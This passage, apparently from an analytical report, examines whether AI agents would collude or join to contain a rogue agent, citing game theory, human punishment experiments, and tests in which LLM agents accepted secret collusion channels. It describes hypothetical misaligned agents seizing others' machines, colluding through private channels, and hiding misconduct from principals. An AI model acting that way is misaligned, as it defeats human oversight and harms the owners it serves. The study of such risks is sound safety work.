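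The premise about errors is also doubtful if companies train their models in similar ways, since the models may then go wrong in similar ways. Partly aligned AIs could use a method of verifying goals to find each other, but misaligned AIs could also use it to make the lasting agreements they otherwise lack. The reply does show that AIs allying against humans isn't the only possibility. Which alliance forms would depend on how many AIs are partly aligned and how strong they are, which can't be determined from either argument.

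### Can designers make collusion unlikely?

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, considers how the design of AI systems affects whether they collude. He thinks many researchers assume without good reason that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude. Collusion is hardest when there are many systems, they differ from one another, their communication is restricted, they work on one-off tasks instead of dealing with each other repeatedly, and a single defector can ruin the plan.

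Drexler adds that designers often have practical reasons to choose the second arrangement. To get reliable answers, they might have varied systems propose solutions and others look for faults. These systems would use fixed models that remember nothing between tasks. Any one critic could expose a deception. People could then use systems they don't fully trust to work on hard problems, including AI safety.

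Yudkowsky objects that if twenty systems much smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, people should not expect to prevent it. The systems might, for example, model one another and cooperate with those likely to reciprocate, or find a strategy that no human has thought of. Drexler replies that he claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that doesn't would not refute him. Yudkowsky accepts that fairly weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asks how they could protect the world from stronger ones built a few months later. Drexler answers that they could help plan and build strong defences in advance.

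Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree partly about what a superintelligent system is. Yudkowsky imagines agents that have lasting goals and would look for ways around any restriction, while Drexler imagines systems that perform a task very well and may have no goals beyond it. Drexler's case is convincing for a set of systems that one careful developer controls, and he is right to put the burden of proof on those who call collusion inevitable. His case is much less reassuring about A, B, C and D, which have long-running goals and different owners and operate on an open network. Copies of one model are another difficulty, because Drexler advises counting them as a single source of information, which a developer can do but which can't be enforced on an open network.

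### Experiments with offers of secret collusion

Experiments can at least test whether current models will collude given the chance. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered language-model agents a secret tool that would give them an advantage in two four-player games. One was a bluffing card game, and in the other, players gathered apples and had to keep a river clean so that more would grow. The tool provided either a private channel or private strategic hints. An agent that accepted it had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

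The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the twelve models still accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, and only Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. With neutral wording, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90%, while Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49%. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted neutrally worded offers of tools they had refused when told the tools were unfair. D would choose its own wording, so it could avoid calling its offer unfair.

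One agent could still block an alliance by refusing to join. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of these alliances formed. But Claude also refused tools that were openly available to every player, so its refusals don't show that it could tell fair help from unfair. Qwen, by contrast, accepted the fair tools and refused the unfair ones.

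The players' instructions explain some of the results. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise points and survival, GPT-4.1 accepted hints 14% of the time, down from 100%, but it still always accepted the private channel, and all eight open-weight models behaved as before. Accepting an advantage in a game is also very different from helping to overpower people. The experiment is better evidence that an outsider can recruit agents than that agents would form such alliances on their own.

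Nakamura and colleagues came closer to testing the latter. They put agents in cooperative tasks, such as allocating software work and transferring hospital patients, and gave two of them a secret channel without telling them to collude. With 11 of 19 models, the pair gained an advantage over the others compared with runs without the channel. That count alone is weak evidence, since 19 coin tosses produce 11 or more heads about a third of the time. Only two models' conversations scored at least one point higher for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5. When the experimenters told the pair to maximise its own reward, it gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models. Some agents planned to collude but chose actions that didn't achieve it.

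In the hospital task, pairs that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than pairs of ordinary departments. If D can recruit only one partner, it may therefore do better with a weak agent that controls access to shared resources than with a stronger one that doesn't.

### Conditions that help good and bad coalitions alike

Most of the conditions that would hold A, B and C together would also hold together a coalition led by D. Either group benefits if its members can talk privately, check each other's promises and expect to deal with each other again. Drexler's restrictions would hinder both groups, so a network that blocks communication between agents to prevent plots might also stop B from warning C.

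The best measures against a bad coalition exploit its usual need for secrecy. Aligned agents can communicate through a channel that people monitor, and Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the secret channel significantly reduced collusion. A secret coalition is also more likely to be exposed as it grows. If each of ten plotters has a 5% chance of informing on the others, the plot has about a 60% chance of staying secret. A group of ten defenders that needs any eight of its members would have about a 99% chance of success if each member had a 5% chance of failing. The defenders' advantage shrinks once a bad coalition is strong enough to act openly.

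People can use divide-and-rule too. Competition authorities offer leniency to the first firm that reports a cartel, and the owners of a network could promise a misaligned agent something it values for exposing the others. But such an offer has little effect on agents that share a goal, for the same reason that D's bribes have little effect on aligned agents that share one. Copies of one misaligned model might all want the same outcome and not care which copy survives to bring it about. In that case, people would have nothing to offer one copy for betraying the rest, and the copies could hold together as firmly as the best aligned coalition.

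## Why an agent would pay to punish on others' behalf

D does not need to bribe or threaten an agent that would do nothing anyway. Suppose D takes over A's machines and leaves B and C alone. If B and C do nothing, D can take B's machines next while C still does nothing, and D never has to face a coalition. To prevent this, some agents must act against D when it wrongs another agent.

*Third-party punishment* means accepting a loss to penalise someone who wronged another agent. Suppose D attacks A's machines. A defends itself if it blocks the attack, and retaliates if it hits back afterwards. B punishes as a third party if it stops selling D a service because of what D did to A, and gives up the income. If B does this only because it expects to be D's next victim, it is defending itself early. Self-interest easily explains self-defence, but it is harder to explain why B would accept a loss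 when D is no danger to it.

Unlike containment, which takes away D's ability to do harm, punishment makes doing harm unprofitable for D, so it works only on an agent that responds to losses.

### What bystanders do in the laboratory

People pay to punish on behalf of strangers, at least in experiments. In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) gave one player 100 points and let that player pass up to 50 of them to a second player, who had none. A third player had 50 points and could spend them to fine the first player, who lost 3 points for each point spent. The players were anonymous and played only once, so the third player could not gain by punishing.

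About 60% of the third players still fined anyone who passed on less than half. When the first player gave nothing, the average fine was 42 points. But the fines were slightly too small to deter, because the average fine rose by only 8.4 points for every 10 that a player kept back.

Another experiment compared outsiders with victims. Two players each had 10 points and could keep them or hand them over to the other player, and the experimenters tripled any points handed over. A player always earned 10 more points by keeping them. Some 67% of victims punished a partner who kept the points, and 59% of outsiders punished a player who had done this to a cooperative partner. The two groups differed mostly in how much they spent on punishment. Victims took away an average of 25 points, more than the 10 gained by keeping them, while an outsider took away only about 9.

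By these figures, two outsiders would have been enough, since together they would have taken away about 19 points. Fehr and Fischbacher likewise conclude that enforcing the norm takes more than one third party, and they think several are often present in real life. But when there are several bystanders, each may leave the punishing to the others. These experiments could not test this, because each offender faced only one possible punisher.

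*Punishment* (Raihani and Bshary, 2019) reviews evidence that people often decline to punish outside the laboratory, where they can instead withhold help, walk away or compensate the victim. Even in laboratory games, members of small-scale societies punish on others' behalf less often. Raihani and Bshary also doubt that the main purpose of punishment is to reform wrongdoers. In one experiment, people who contributed nothing to a common fund punished as much as those who contributed. A fine that takes 3 points from the target and 1 from the punisher also improves the punisher's position relative to the target, which may be part of why people punish.

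### Second-order free-riding

Suppose ten agents share a network. Punishing D uses 3 units of the punisher's resources but deters thefts that would have taken 1 unit from each of the ten agents. The group saves 10 units and uses 3, but the punisher ends up 2 units worse off, while the other nine each save 1 unit without contributing anything. An agent can therefore obey every rule and still take advantage of those who enforce the rules, by benefiting from punishment and leaving others to carry it out. This is called *second-order free-riding*.

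Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe the problem in evolutionary terms. Punishers provide a public good that individuals who cooperate but never punish can exploit. The punishers then do worse than these free riders and should gradually disappear, leaving nothing to sustain cooperation. Henrich and Boyd note that even if a punisher gains more than it loses by punishing, punishment can spread only to a modest share of the population, because one more punisher adds little once others are punishing.

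A group could also punish members that fail to punish, but this has the same problem, since someone has to give something up to carry out that punishment too.

### Punishing only when enough others will

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) offers an explanation for why an agent would punish on others' behalf. In its model, punishers count their supporters before they act. This is based on anthropologists' reports that people gossip first, find out who agrees with them, and punish together if they expect it to work. In most earlier models, a punisher acts alone and automatically whenever someone breaks a rule.

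Groups of *n* individuals form at random from a large population. Their first period together has three stages:

1. **Signalling.** Each member can signal that it is willing to punish. The signal costs *q*, which is high enough that nobody gains by signalling and then failing to punish.
2. **Cooperation.** Each member decides whether to cooperate. Cooperating costs the cooperator *c* and gives every member *b*/*n*, where *b* > *c* > *b*/*n*. The group gains from each act of cooperation, but the cooperator loses.
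3. **Punishment.** If a quorum signalled, its members punish everyone who did not cooperate. Each target loses *p*, which is more than it saved by holding back. Without a quorum, the punishers neither cooperate nor punish.

Later periods have only the last two stages. As long as punishment continues, everyone cooperates except a fraction *e*, who hold back by mistake or because they would lose an unusually large amount by cooperating. The group lasts an average of *T* periods and then breaks up.

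Individuals inherit one of two strategies. *Punishers* signal and follow the rules above. *Nonpunishers* do not signal or punish, and cooperate only after someone has punished them. Each type then reproduces in proportion to its payoff.

When *m* punishers act together against one target, each expects to pay

*k*/*m*^*a*

If *a* = 2, a lone punisher loses *k*, while three punishers lose *k*/9 each, or *k*/3 in total. Punishing together therefore reduces the total loss as well as dividing it. If *a* = 1, three punishers lose *k*/3 each, so the total is still *k*.

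Boyd, Gintis and Bowles think *a* is probably above 1 because a badly outnumbered target can do little harm to anyone. Lanchester's equations for combat support this. When an army with guns destroys a force of 500, doubling the army from 1,000 to 2,000 roughly halves its total losses and cuts each soldier's risk to about a quarter, which corresponds to *a* = 2. In one-against-one sword fights, total losses stay the same whatever the army's size, which corresponds to *a* = 1.

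### Why only the exact quorum rewards its members

The benchmark version has groups of 18 that last an average of 25 periods, with *q*, *k* and *p* each equal to 1.5*c*, *a* equal to 2, and *e* equal to 10%. For this example, *b* is 2*c* and the quorum is six. The table shows roughly what an individual gains or loses over the life of the group by being a punisher instead of a nonpunisher, calculated from the model's rules.

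| Punishers in the group, including this one | *a* = 2 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Five or fewer | −1.5*c* | −1.5*c* |
| Exactly six | +14*c* | +3*c* |
| Seven | −2.6*c* | −12*c* |

If a group has five or fewer punishers, a punisher signals at a loss because the group still doesn't cooperate. With seven, the other six would have kept the group cooperating without it. Its decision determines whether the whole group cooperates only when there are exactly six, and then the reward is large. Evolution favours punishers if groups with exactly six are common enough to make up for the losses in other groups.

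The population can therefore settle with either no punishers or a stable mixture of punishers and nonpunishers. If punishers become too common in the mixture, many groups have more than they need, and the surplus punishers do worse. If punishers become somewhat too rare, more groups have exactly the quorum, and punishers do better again. The average payoff is higher in the mixed population than in the one without punishers.

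A quorum can also be too small. When *b* is 2*c*, punishers can't survive with a quorum below four, because two or three individuals lose too much by punishing the rest. With a quorum of two, each punisher would end up about 6*c* worse off even in a group with exactly two punishers. Each punisher loses less with a larger quorum, but groups won't often reach it until there are more punishers in the population.

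That makes it hard for a new strategy to spread, because a rare punisher is usually the only one in its group, so it uses resources to signal and gets nothing back. Some *assortment*, a tendency for similar individuals to end up together, can solve the problem. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles set the relatedness within groups at 0.07, a rough estimate for human foragers. At that level, rare punishers spread if *b* is 4*c* and the quorum is no more than four, but they still fail if *b* is only 2*c*. A quorum of four in a group of 18 secures about two thirds of the possible gains from cooperation.

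When *a* is 1, punishers must be much more common before they can persist because, as the table shows, a punisher gains only 3*c* by joining an exact quorum but loses 12*c* by being one punisher too many.

In the model, punishers persist even though second-order free riders remain. Suppose some individuals cooperate from the start when they see a quorum, but never punish. They replace ordinary nonpunishers because they avoid the early punishment. They don't replace the punishers, because groups without a quorum lose the benefits of cooperation. The population ends up with about as many punishers as before. Liars that signal but never punish are a greater danger, and signaling has to reduce their payoff enough to keep them out.

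In the earlier example with a quorum of three, A, B and C stayed together and E stayed out for the same reason. In the model, agents may also do better if they ask who is willing before anyone takes a risk.

### When the target can hit back

The model assumes that a quorum always succeeds in punishing its target, and that no member of the group is stronger than the others. Neither assumption holds when the group includes D. If each punisher loses ten times as much by punishing D as by punishing an ordinary agent, it takes about 3.2 times as many punishers to bring each one's loss back down when *a* = 2, and ten times as many when *a* = 1. The penalty must also be larger if it may fail. A, B and C have a 12/22 chance of beating D if their strengths add, so the threat deters a theft only if the penalty is more than 1.8 times what D would gain.

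People seem to take such risks into account. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life* (Molho, Tybur and colleagues, 2020), 257 people in the Netherlands reported 1,507 violations over two weeks and said how they had responded. In the daily reports, they gossiped about the offender in 44% of cases, confronted them in 35% and avoided them in 35%. People with less power than the offender were less likely to confront and more likely to gossip or avoid. They were also less likely to confront someone over a more serious wrong, perhaps because a person who has done something terrible may do it again.

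Observers in this study wanted to punish about as much as victims did but were much less likely to confront the offender, so a lack of concern doesn't explain their restraint. The results are self-reported and can't establish causation, but they fit the idea that bystanders hold back when they have less to gain from taking the risk.

A's version of gossip would be to warn B, and its version of avoidance would be to refuse to trade with D. Both are safer than an attack. But refusing to trade hurts D only if D needs something that A provides, and even then D may be able to steal it.

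The punisher's standing matters too. In *Both Loved and Feared*, Gordon, Madden and Lea (2014) had students read short stories about people who intervened in other people's conflicts. The students liked a man who stopped a mugging more than one who fought off his own mugger. In another story, they liked the intervener equally whether he succeeded or failed. But they expected only a dominant person to succeed, and thought a subordinate would be more likely to face retaliation. If the students' expectations are right, the weak can seldom earn the good reputation that might make punishing worthwhile. The study did not test whether those expectations hold for real people.

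### Leaving it to the strongest

When one punisher is enough, groups often leave the job to the member who loses least by doing it. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) reports an experiment with groups of four in which one member could steal half of what each of the others had. Any of the three victims could pay to return everyone's money. In some groups all three faced the same cost, and in others one "strong" member had a slightly lower cost. Punishing cost more than the punisher got back in some conditions and less in others. In the second half of the experiment, a punished thief also paid a penalty.

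| Cost of punishing | At least one victim punished | Exactly one punished | Thefts once there was a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the benefit, equal for all | 44% | 35% | 63% |
| Above the benefit, lower for one | 60% | 53% | 41% |
| Below the benefit, equal for all | 73% | 50% | 39% |
| Below the benefit, lower for one | 81% | 66% | 21% |

Without talking to each other, group members relied mainly on the strong one to punish, even when that member lost money by doing so. This made punishment more likely and less wasteful, and reduced theft. A small difference between members was enough for everyone to recognize who should punish.

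Three equal agents lack such a cue and may all wait for one another. Suppose that each gains *U* if anyone punishes, and that punishing costs *K*, which is less than *U*. In the equilibrium where *N* agents all act with the same probability, each must be indifferent between acting and waiting. That happens when *K* equals *U* times the chance that none of the others acts. The chance that nobody acts at all is then

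(*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

If *K* is half of *U*, the formula predicts that at least one of three agents will act 65% of the time, but at least one of ten will act only 54% of the time. Adding possible punishers can therefore make punishment less likely. In Diekmann and Przepiorka's groups, at least one member punished 73% of the time, somewhat more than the 65% the formula predicts for them.

These punishers were all victims, the thief couldn't hit back, and one punisher was always enough. Against D, the same habit could be harmful. C alone has only a 33% chance against D, but A and B might still expect C to deal with the problem because C is the strongest of the three. They need a cue that prompts all three to act.

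### Retaliation and unequal power in experiments

In most laboratory games, the target of a punishment cannot retaliate. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, allowed targets to punish their punishers. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. People wasted much of their money on feuds, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. The 2004 working paper on the experiment reports that cooperation declined over time whether groups stayed together or kept changing.

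Balafoutas, Grechenig and Nikiforakis (2014), in *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions*, found that many people in a three-person game took revenge on an outsider who had punished them, although they would never meet again. The threat of revenge also made outsiders much less willing to punish. Yet the people they could punish behaved no more selfishly than when revenge was impossible. Perhaps they did not foresee how far the outsiders would hold back, but an agent as capable as D might foresee it easily.

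Retaliation against punishers doesn't always ruin cooperation. In an experiment by Andrighetto and colleagues (2016), contributions and earnings were higher whenever people could communicate, whether or not they could also retaliate. A comparison with earlier experiments showed no sign that retaliation had lowered cooperation. Talking beforehand may make it easier for punishers to support one another and harder for an offender to treat a fine as a personal attack.

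Unequal power is not always harmful. In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) let some players impose larger fines than others. Groups with unequal players cooperated as much as groups with equal players, after controlling for the average effectiveness of their fines. The stronger players contributed about as much as the others, punished more and earned more. This result is encouraging for groups whose strongest member keeps the rules, but it may not apply to the question about D, where the strongest agent breaks them.

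A theoretical model suggests that too much inequality can cause respect for others' property to collapse suddenly. In *Evolutionary routes to stable ownership*, Hare, Reeve and Blossey (2016) model animals that can respect one another's possessions or raid them. Under a strategy called Restraint With Retaliation, an animal leaves others' property alone but fights back if another raids its own. This strategy is stable while the animals' holdings are fairly similar. According to Raihani and Bshary, once inequality between those who hold resources and those who seek them passes a threshold, raiding takes over until the inequality falls.

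Hare and colleagues assume that all the animals are equally good at fighting and differ only in their possessions, so their model doesn't show that respect for property fails once one agent becomes strong enough. The danger they describe comes from an agent that has little and sees a neighbour with a lot. D might be that agent at first, if it controls few machines and its neighbours control many. If it succeeds in robbing them, the positions reverse, and its victims might then have the most to gain from raiding. The model doesn't address how the threshold moves when the agents also differ in strength.

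### Punishment can uphold any rule

Even punishment that works can do harm. The best-known objection is in the title of Boyd and Richerson (1992), *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. If an agent loses *c* by following a rule and *p* in penalties by breaking it, the agent does best to follow the rule whenever *p* is greater than *c*, whatever the rule is. If the group also punishes members that refuse to punish, a rule that benefits nobody can last indefinitely, because each member would lose by being the first to ignore it.

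Suppose that most agents on a network punish any agent that tells its principal about another agent's misconduct. B might discover D's break-in and say nothing, because it would lose its trading partners by reporting it. The rule can hold even if the other agents dislike it and gain nothing from D's break-in, as long as they expect one another to enforce it. Such a rule could also arise by accident, for example if agents cut off partners that cause delays, and reports to principals cause delays.

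The ability to leave limits this danger. If agents can do reasonably well alone, they will leave when a rule makes them worse off than that, so punishment can sustain only rules under which members do better than they would alone. But agents that run on one shared network and depend on its services may have nowhere else to go. Punishers also sometimes pick the wrong targets, as in experiments mentioned by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which people fined the more cooperative members of their group.

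The quorum offers little protection here, since a majority can agree on a bad rule as easily as on a good one. The cases differ in the rule itself and in who can change it. Principals who want their agents to punish on others' behalf would therefore have to specify which offences warrant punishment and keep the power to overrule the agents.

### Agents that people train and design

A developer can make every copy of a model a punisher, whereas natural selection has to start from a population with none and add them one at a time. Whether punishers are too rare therefore depends on the developer's market share. Suppose a group of 18 agents forms at random and needs a quorum of four punishers. If 5% of all agents are punishers, the group has a quorum about 1% of the time. If one company supplies 30% of all agents and makes them all punishers, the group has a quorum 84% of the time.

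The costs remain no matter who creates the agents. Three agents that attack D together still share the risk, and a fourth may still add little. These parts of the model describe the consequences of actions, so they should apply to AI agents as well as to people, as long as the costs and benefits have the form the model assumes.

Market competition may also bring back second-order free-riding. A customer who buys an agent to run a business has little reason to want it to spend money and risk an attack over a stranger's stolen machines. If rival developers sell agents that don't punish on others' behalf, customers may prefer those, and the punishers will lose market share, much as punishers in the model leave fewer offspring. Training could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If developers reward agents only for finishing their own tasks, an agent that stops to help a stranger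 will score worse, and further training will weaken its tendency to help.

Alignment can remove the motive that leads people to punish on others' behalf. Fehr and Fischbacher suspect that the outsiders in their experiments punished out of anger at unfairness, but those people were spending their own money. An agent that spends its principal's money out of anger is not serving the principal, unless the principal also cares about the victim or expects to benefit later. Only agents that share a goal can do without a taste for punishment, because when D steals from A, B loses too.

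Principals could restore the motive to punish by agreeing to share the cost. For example, the businesses on a network might all contribute to a fund that repays any agent's owner for the cost of punishing D, including damage from retaliation. If the fund pays in full, no owner loses by letting its agent take part. Businesses could still free-ride by not contributing, but contributions are easier to enforce than punishment because members can make contributing a condition of joining the network.

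An AI agent may also risk less than a person would by punishing D. An owner who keeps a backup can restore the agent if D retaliates by destroying the running copy. But D could instead target the principal's money or data, and restoring the agent would not recover the money.

The largest difference may be in how the target responds to punishment. In the model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, a nonpunisher starts to cooperate after one punishment, because it will stay in the group and wants to avoid another. D might do the same if it expects to keep trading with the others for a long time. But if it expects one successful attack to give it control of the whole network, no later penalty would deter it. Agents disposed to punish might therefore deter many small thefts but not that attack, which they could defeat only by containing D before the attack succeeds.

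## Communication and knowing that others will act

A, B and C may do nothing even if they all want D contained, D has bribed none of them, and each accepts its share of the risk. If a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, no agent can win without the other two, so before exposing itself, each has to judge whether the others will act.

### How sure an agent must be

When A, B and C contain D together, each of the three gains a net 3. So far an agent that joined a failed attempt lost only 1, but D might well retaliate. Suppose retaliation raises that loss to 6. An agent that stays out still gets 0. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Like the earlier game between X and Y, it has one equilibrium in which everyone joins and another in which nobody does.

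Let *G* be an agent's gain from success, *L* its loss from a failed attempt, and *P* the chance that enough others join. Joining is worth *PG* − (1 − *P*)*L*, so the agent should join if

*P* ≥ *L*/(*G* + *L*)

With a gain of 3 and a loss of 6, *P* must be at least 2/3. Both of the other agents have to join, so if they decide independently, each must be about 82% likely to join, since 0.82 × 0.82 is about 2/3.

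| Loss from a failed attempt | Chance needed that both others join | Chance needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 67% | 82% |
| 27 | 90% | 95% |

An agent that is 80% sure of each ally should therefore stay out when it stands to lose 6, and allies that can work this out have less reason to join. A shared fund that compensates punishers would also help, since cutting the loss from 6 to 1 makes an agent willing to join when it is only 50% sure of each ally.

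Shared goals lower the threshold for attacking but don't remove it. Suppose that each agent cares about the total of all three payoffs. If B and C attack, A's joining changes the total from a loss of 12 to a gain of 9, an improvement of 21. If either of them stays out, A's joining reduces the total by 6. A should therefore join if the chance that both attack is at least 6/27, or about 22%. If B and C are equally likely to attack and decide independently, each must be at least about 47% likely to attack.

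The agents can tell one another that they will join, but whether the others should believe them depends on what a liar would gain. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000), a survey of coordination under uncertainty, discusses a case in which honest talk can produce the best outcome, provided that neither player benefits when the other takes the risk alone. A has no reason to lure B and C into an attack that must fail, unless the attack would keep D busy elsewhere. The fourth agent, E, is less trustworthy because it gains 4 if the other three contain D without it, so it has a reason to promise help that it doesn't intend to give.

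### Why another acknowledgement doesn't settle the matter

Honest messages can still get lost. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) analyse the *coordinated attack problem*. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

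The first general sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. The first general doesn't know it arrived, and so won't attack. The second general sends back an acknowledgement, but doesn't know whether it arrived, and knows the first general won't attack without it. A third message leaves the first general with the same doubt, and so on.

When messages can get lost, no number of them can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guaranteed one after *k* + 1 messages, and no plan could do it with fewer. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. Without any messages, the generals have no plan to attack. So under any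 plan that never sends one general in alone, neither general ever attacks.

Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that generals who are certain to attack together must have common knowledge of the attack, but each delivered message adds at most one level of "everyone knows". Reliable delivery doesn't solve the problem if the timing is uncertain. If a message may arrive at once or a second later, each further level takes another second, so the agents never reach common knowledge.

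This proof is about certainty, and real generals would presumably settle for a high probability of success. In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) showed that even a very long exchange of messages may not provide that. His example applies to containment if we suppose that any two agents can contain D. Only B can see whether D has broken in. If D has, B's system alerts C, and the two agents' systems automatically reply to each other until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. Each agent gains 3 if both attack after a break-in, but an agent loses 6 if it attacks alone or when there was no break-in. The chance of a break-in is 49%, a figure taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

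1. If C receives nothing, it is 99% sure that there was no break-in, so it stays out.
2. If B sends the alert and hears nothing back, either the alert got lost or C's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can get lost only if the alert arrived. B therefore thinks the chance that C has the alert is just under a half. It needs 2/3, so it stays out.
3. If C replies and hears nothing more, either its reply got lost, which leaves B in the position just described, or B's next message did. The first is again slightly more likely, so C stays out.

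Repeating the same step rules out an attack after four messages, or even four hundred. After four hundred, both agents know about the break-in, know that the other knows, and so on for hundreds of levels, but neither acts.

The argument works only because an agent loses more by attacking alone than it gains from success. If the loss were 1, a chance of just under a half that the other would attack would be enough to justify attacking, and B and C could attack as soon as both knew of the break-in. Adding agents doesn't help by itself. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds with more than two players who hold public meetings but never all meet at once. A, B and C might be in that position if each pair had a channel but no channel connected all three.

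### When nearly common knowledge is enough

In 1989, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet found a condition for coordination that doesn't require certainty, which Morris and Shin explain. A group *p*-believes a fact if every member thinks its probability is at least *p*. The fact is *common p-belief* if the group *p*-believes it, *p*-believes that it *p*-believes it, and so on without end. Suppose that joining is each agent's best choice whenever it thinks the probability that the others will join is at least *p*. Then there is an equilibrium in which they all join whenever the facts that make joining worthwhile are common *p*-belief. No level of belief has to be certain, but the levels must still be endless, since hundreds of levels of near-certainty weren't enough for B and C.

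A single broadcast can make the weaker agents confident enough to act together. Suppose A, B and C each have an independent 95% chance of receiving an announcement of D's break-in. An agent that receives it thinks there is a 90% chance that both others did, well above the 67% it needs to join. If each recipient expects other recipients to join, it should join too, and all three attack together 86% of the time.

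The automatic replies in Rubinstein's example therefore make coordination harder. If B's system sent one alert and C's system never replied, B would remain 99% sure that C had received it. B would attack, and C would join 99% of the time. With replies, a single lost message leaves B thinking there is about an even chance that C never received the alert. Engineers usually add acknowledgements to make a system more reliable, but agents that need to act together may do better if they send several copies of one alert and follow a rule to act on it without waiting for a reply.

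### Slightly different estimates of the same danger

Agents can also fail to coordinate because each has its own estimate of how strong D is. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied this kind of uncertainty in 1993 in what they called *global games*. Their example of two investors, as retold by Morris and Shin, also applies to two agents that might attack D. Let θ measure how vulnerable D is. An agent gets θ if both attack, θ − 1 if it attacks alone, and 0 if it stays out.

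If both agents know θ exactly, each should attack when it is above 1 and stay out when it is below 0, whatever the other does. When θ is between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both to attack and also an equilibrium for both to stay out. Now suppose each agent sees only its own estimate of θ, with a small random error.

An agent whose estimate is below 0 stays out. An agent whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks there is an even chance that the other's estimate is lower, in which case the other stays out. Attacking would then lose it at least 0.5 on average, so it stays out too. That gives an agent with a slightly higher estimate a reason to stay out, which in turn gives one to an agent with an estimate slightly higher still. The same reasoning works downward from 1, where agents are sure to attack. The two lines of reasoning meet at ½, where an agent expects the other to attack half the time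 and breaks even by attacking. The only equilibrium is therefore for each agent to attack if its estimate is above ½. This holds however small the errors in the estimates are, and when θ is between 0 and ½, both agents end up worse off than if they had attacked together.

Morris and Shin give a shortcut for larger groups. When the errors are small, an agent usually makes the right choice if it treats every possible number of other joiners as equally likely. In a group of three, either none, one or both of the others may join, so the chance that both do is 1/3. If containment needs all three, joining is worthwhile only if the gain is at least twice the loss. A gain of 3 is enough for a loss of 1 but far too small for a loss of 6. If containment needed all of ten agents, the gain would have to be at least nine times the loss.

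Public information has more influence than its accuracy would justify, because each agent also learns from it what the others have seen. Morris and Shin cite Michael Chwe's research on Super Bowl advertising, which costs more per viewer than other advertising. The companies that pay this premium tend to sell things that people want partly because others buy them. A public estimate of θ also brings back the two equilibria if it is accurate enough compared with the private ones. When the private estimates have a typical error of 0.1, this happens for some values of the public estimate if its typical error is also 0.1, but not if it is 1. A published report that D is weak could therefore set off an attack, and one that D is invincible could prevent an attack even if each agent privately thought D beatable.

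### A ruler who wrongs subjects one at a time

In these games, every agent gains if the attack succeeds. D can remove that common interest by attacking A and leaving B alone. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* treats policing a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens whose positions differ. The table shows the payoffs for a version with one ruler and two subjects, from *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012). Resisting deducts 1 from a subject's payoff and works only if both subjects resist.

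| What happens | Ruler | Victim | Other subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler wrongs nobody, and nobody resists | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| The ruler wrongs one, and nobody resists | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| The ruler wrongs one, and only the victim resists | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| The ruler wrongs one, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |

If the ruler wrongs both subjects and neither resists, each gets 2. They then face an assurance game in which a subject who resists alone loses 1, but each gains 5 if both resist. Resisting is therefore worthwhile for a subject who thinks the other is more than 1/6 likely to resist. If the ruler wrongs only one subject and gives the other a share of the proceeds, the favoured subject gets 9 by doing nothing and 7 by helping the victim resist, so helping is worse even if the victim is certain to resist. Without that share, the other subject would still get 8 by doing nothing, which is more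 than the 7 from helping.

Weingast's answer is to repeat the game. Suppose that each subject resists any wrong to either of them, as long as the other has always done the same. If one ever fails to resist, cooperation ends and the ruler wrongs both from then on. A favoured subject that does nothing gains 2 in the present round but then gets 2 instead of 8 in every later round. With these payoffs, it should resist if it values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. The ruler expects both to resist, so it leaves them alone.

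Cason and Mui object that the ruler remembers too. A ruler can make anyone who helps a victim the next victim. A favoured subject who wants to help must therefore judge whether the victim would return the favour, and takes the victim's place if that guess is wrong. B faces the same risk if it defends A, and whether or not it does, D learns something about which agent to attack next.

### Resistance in the laboratory

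Cason and Mui tested this game on students in the United States and Australia. Their data cover 522 people, including 144 from an earlier experiment of theirs. Groups of one ruler and two subjects stayed together for different lengths of time. In half of the treatments, the two subjects could send each other private, nonbinding messages about whether they intended to resist. The table leaves out the first 20 rounds, when people were still learning the game.

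| How long a group lasted | Both resisted when the ruler wronged one: no messages | With messages | Ruler wronged someone: no messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
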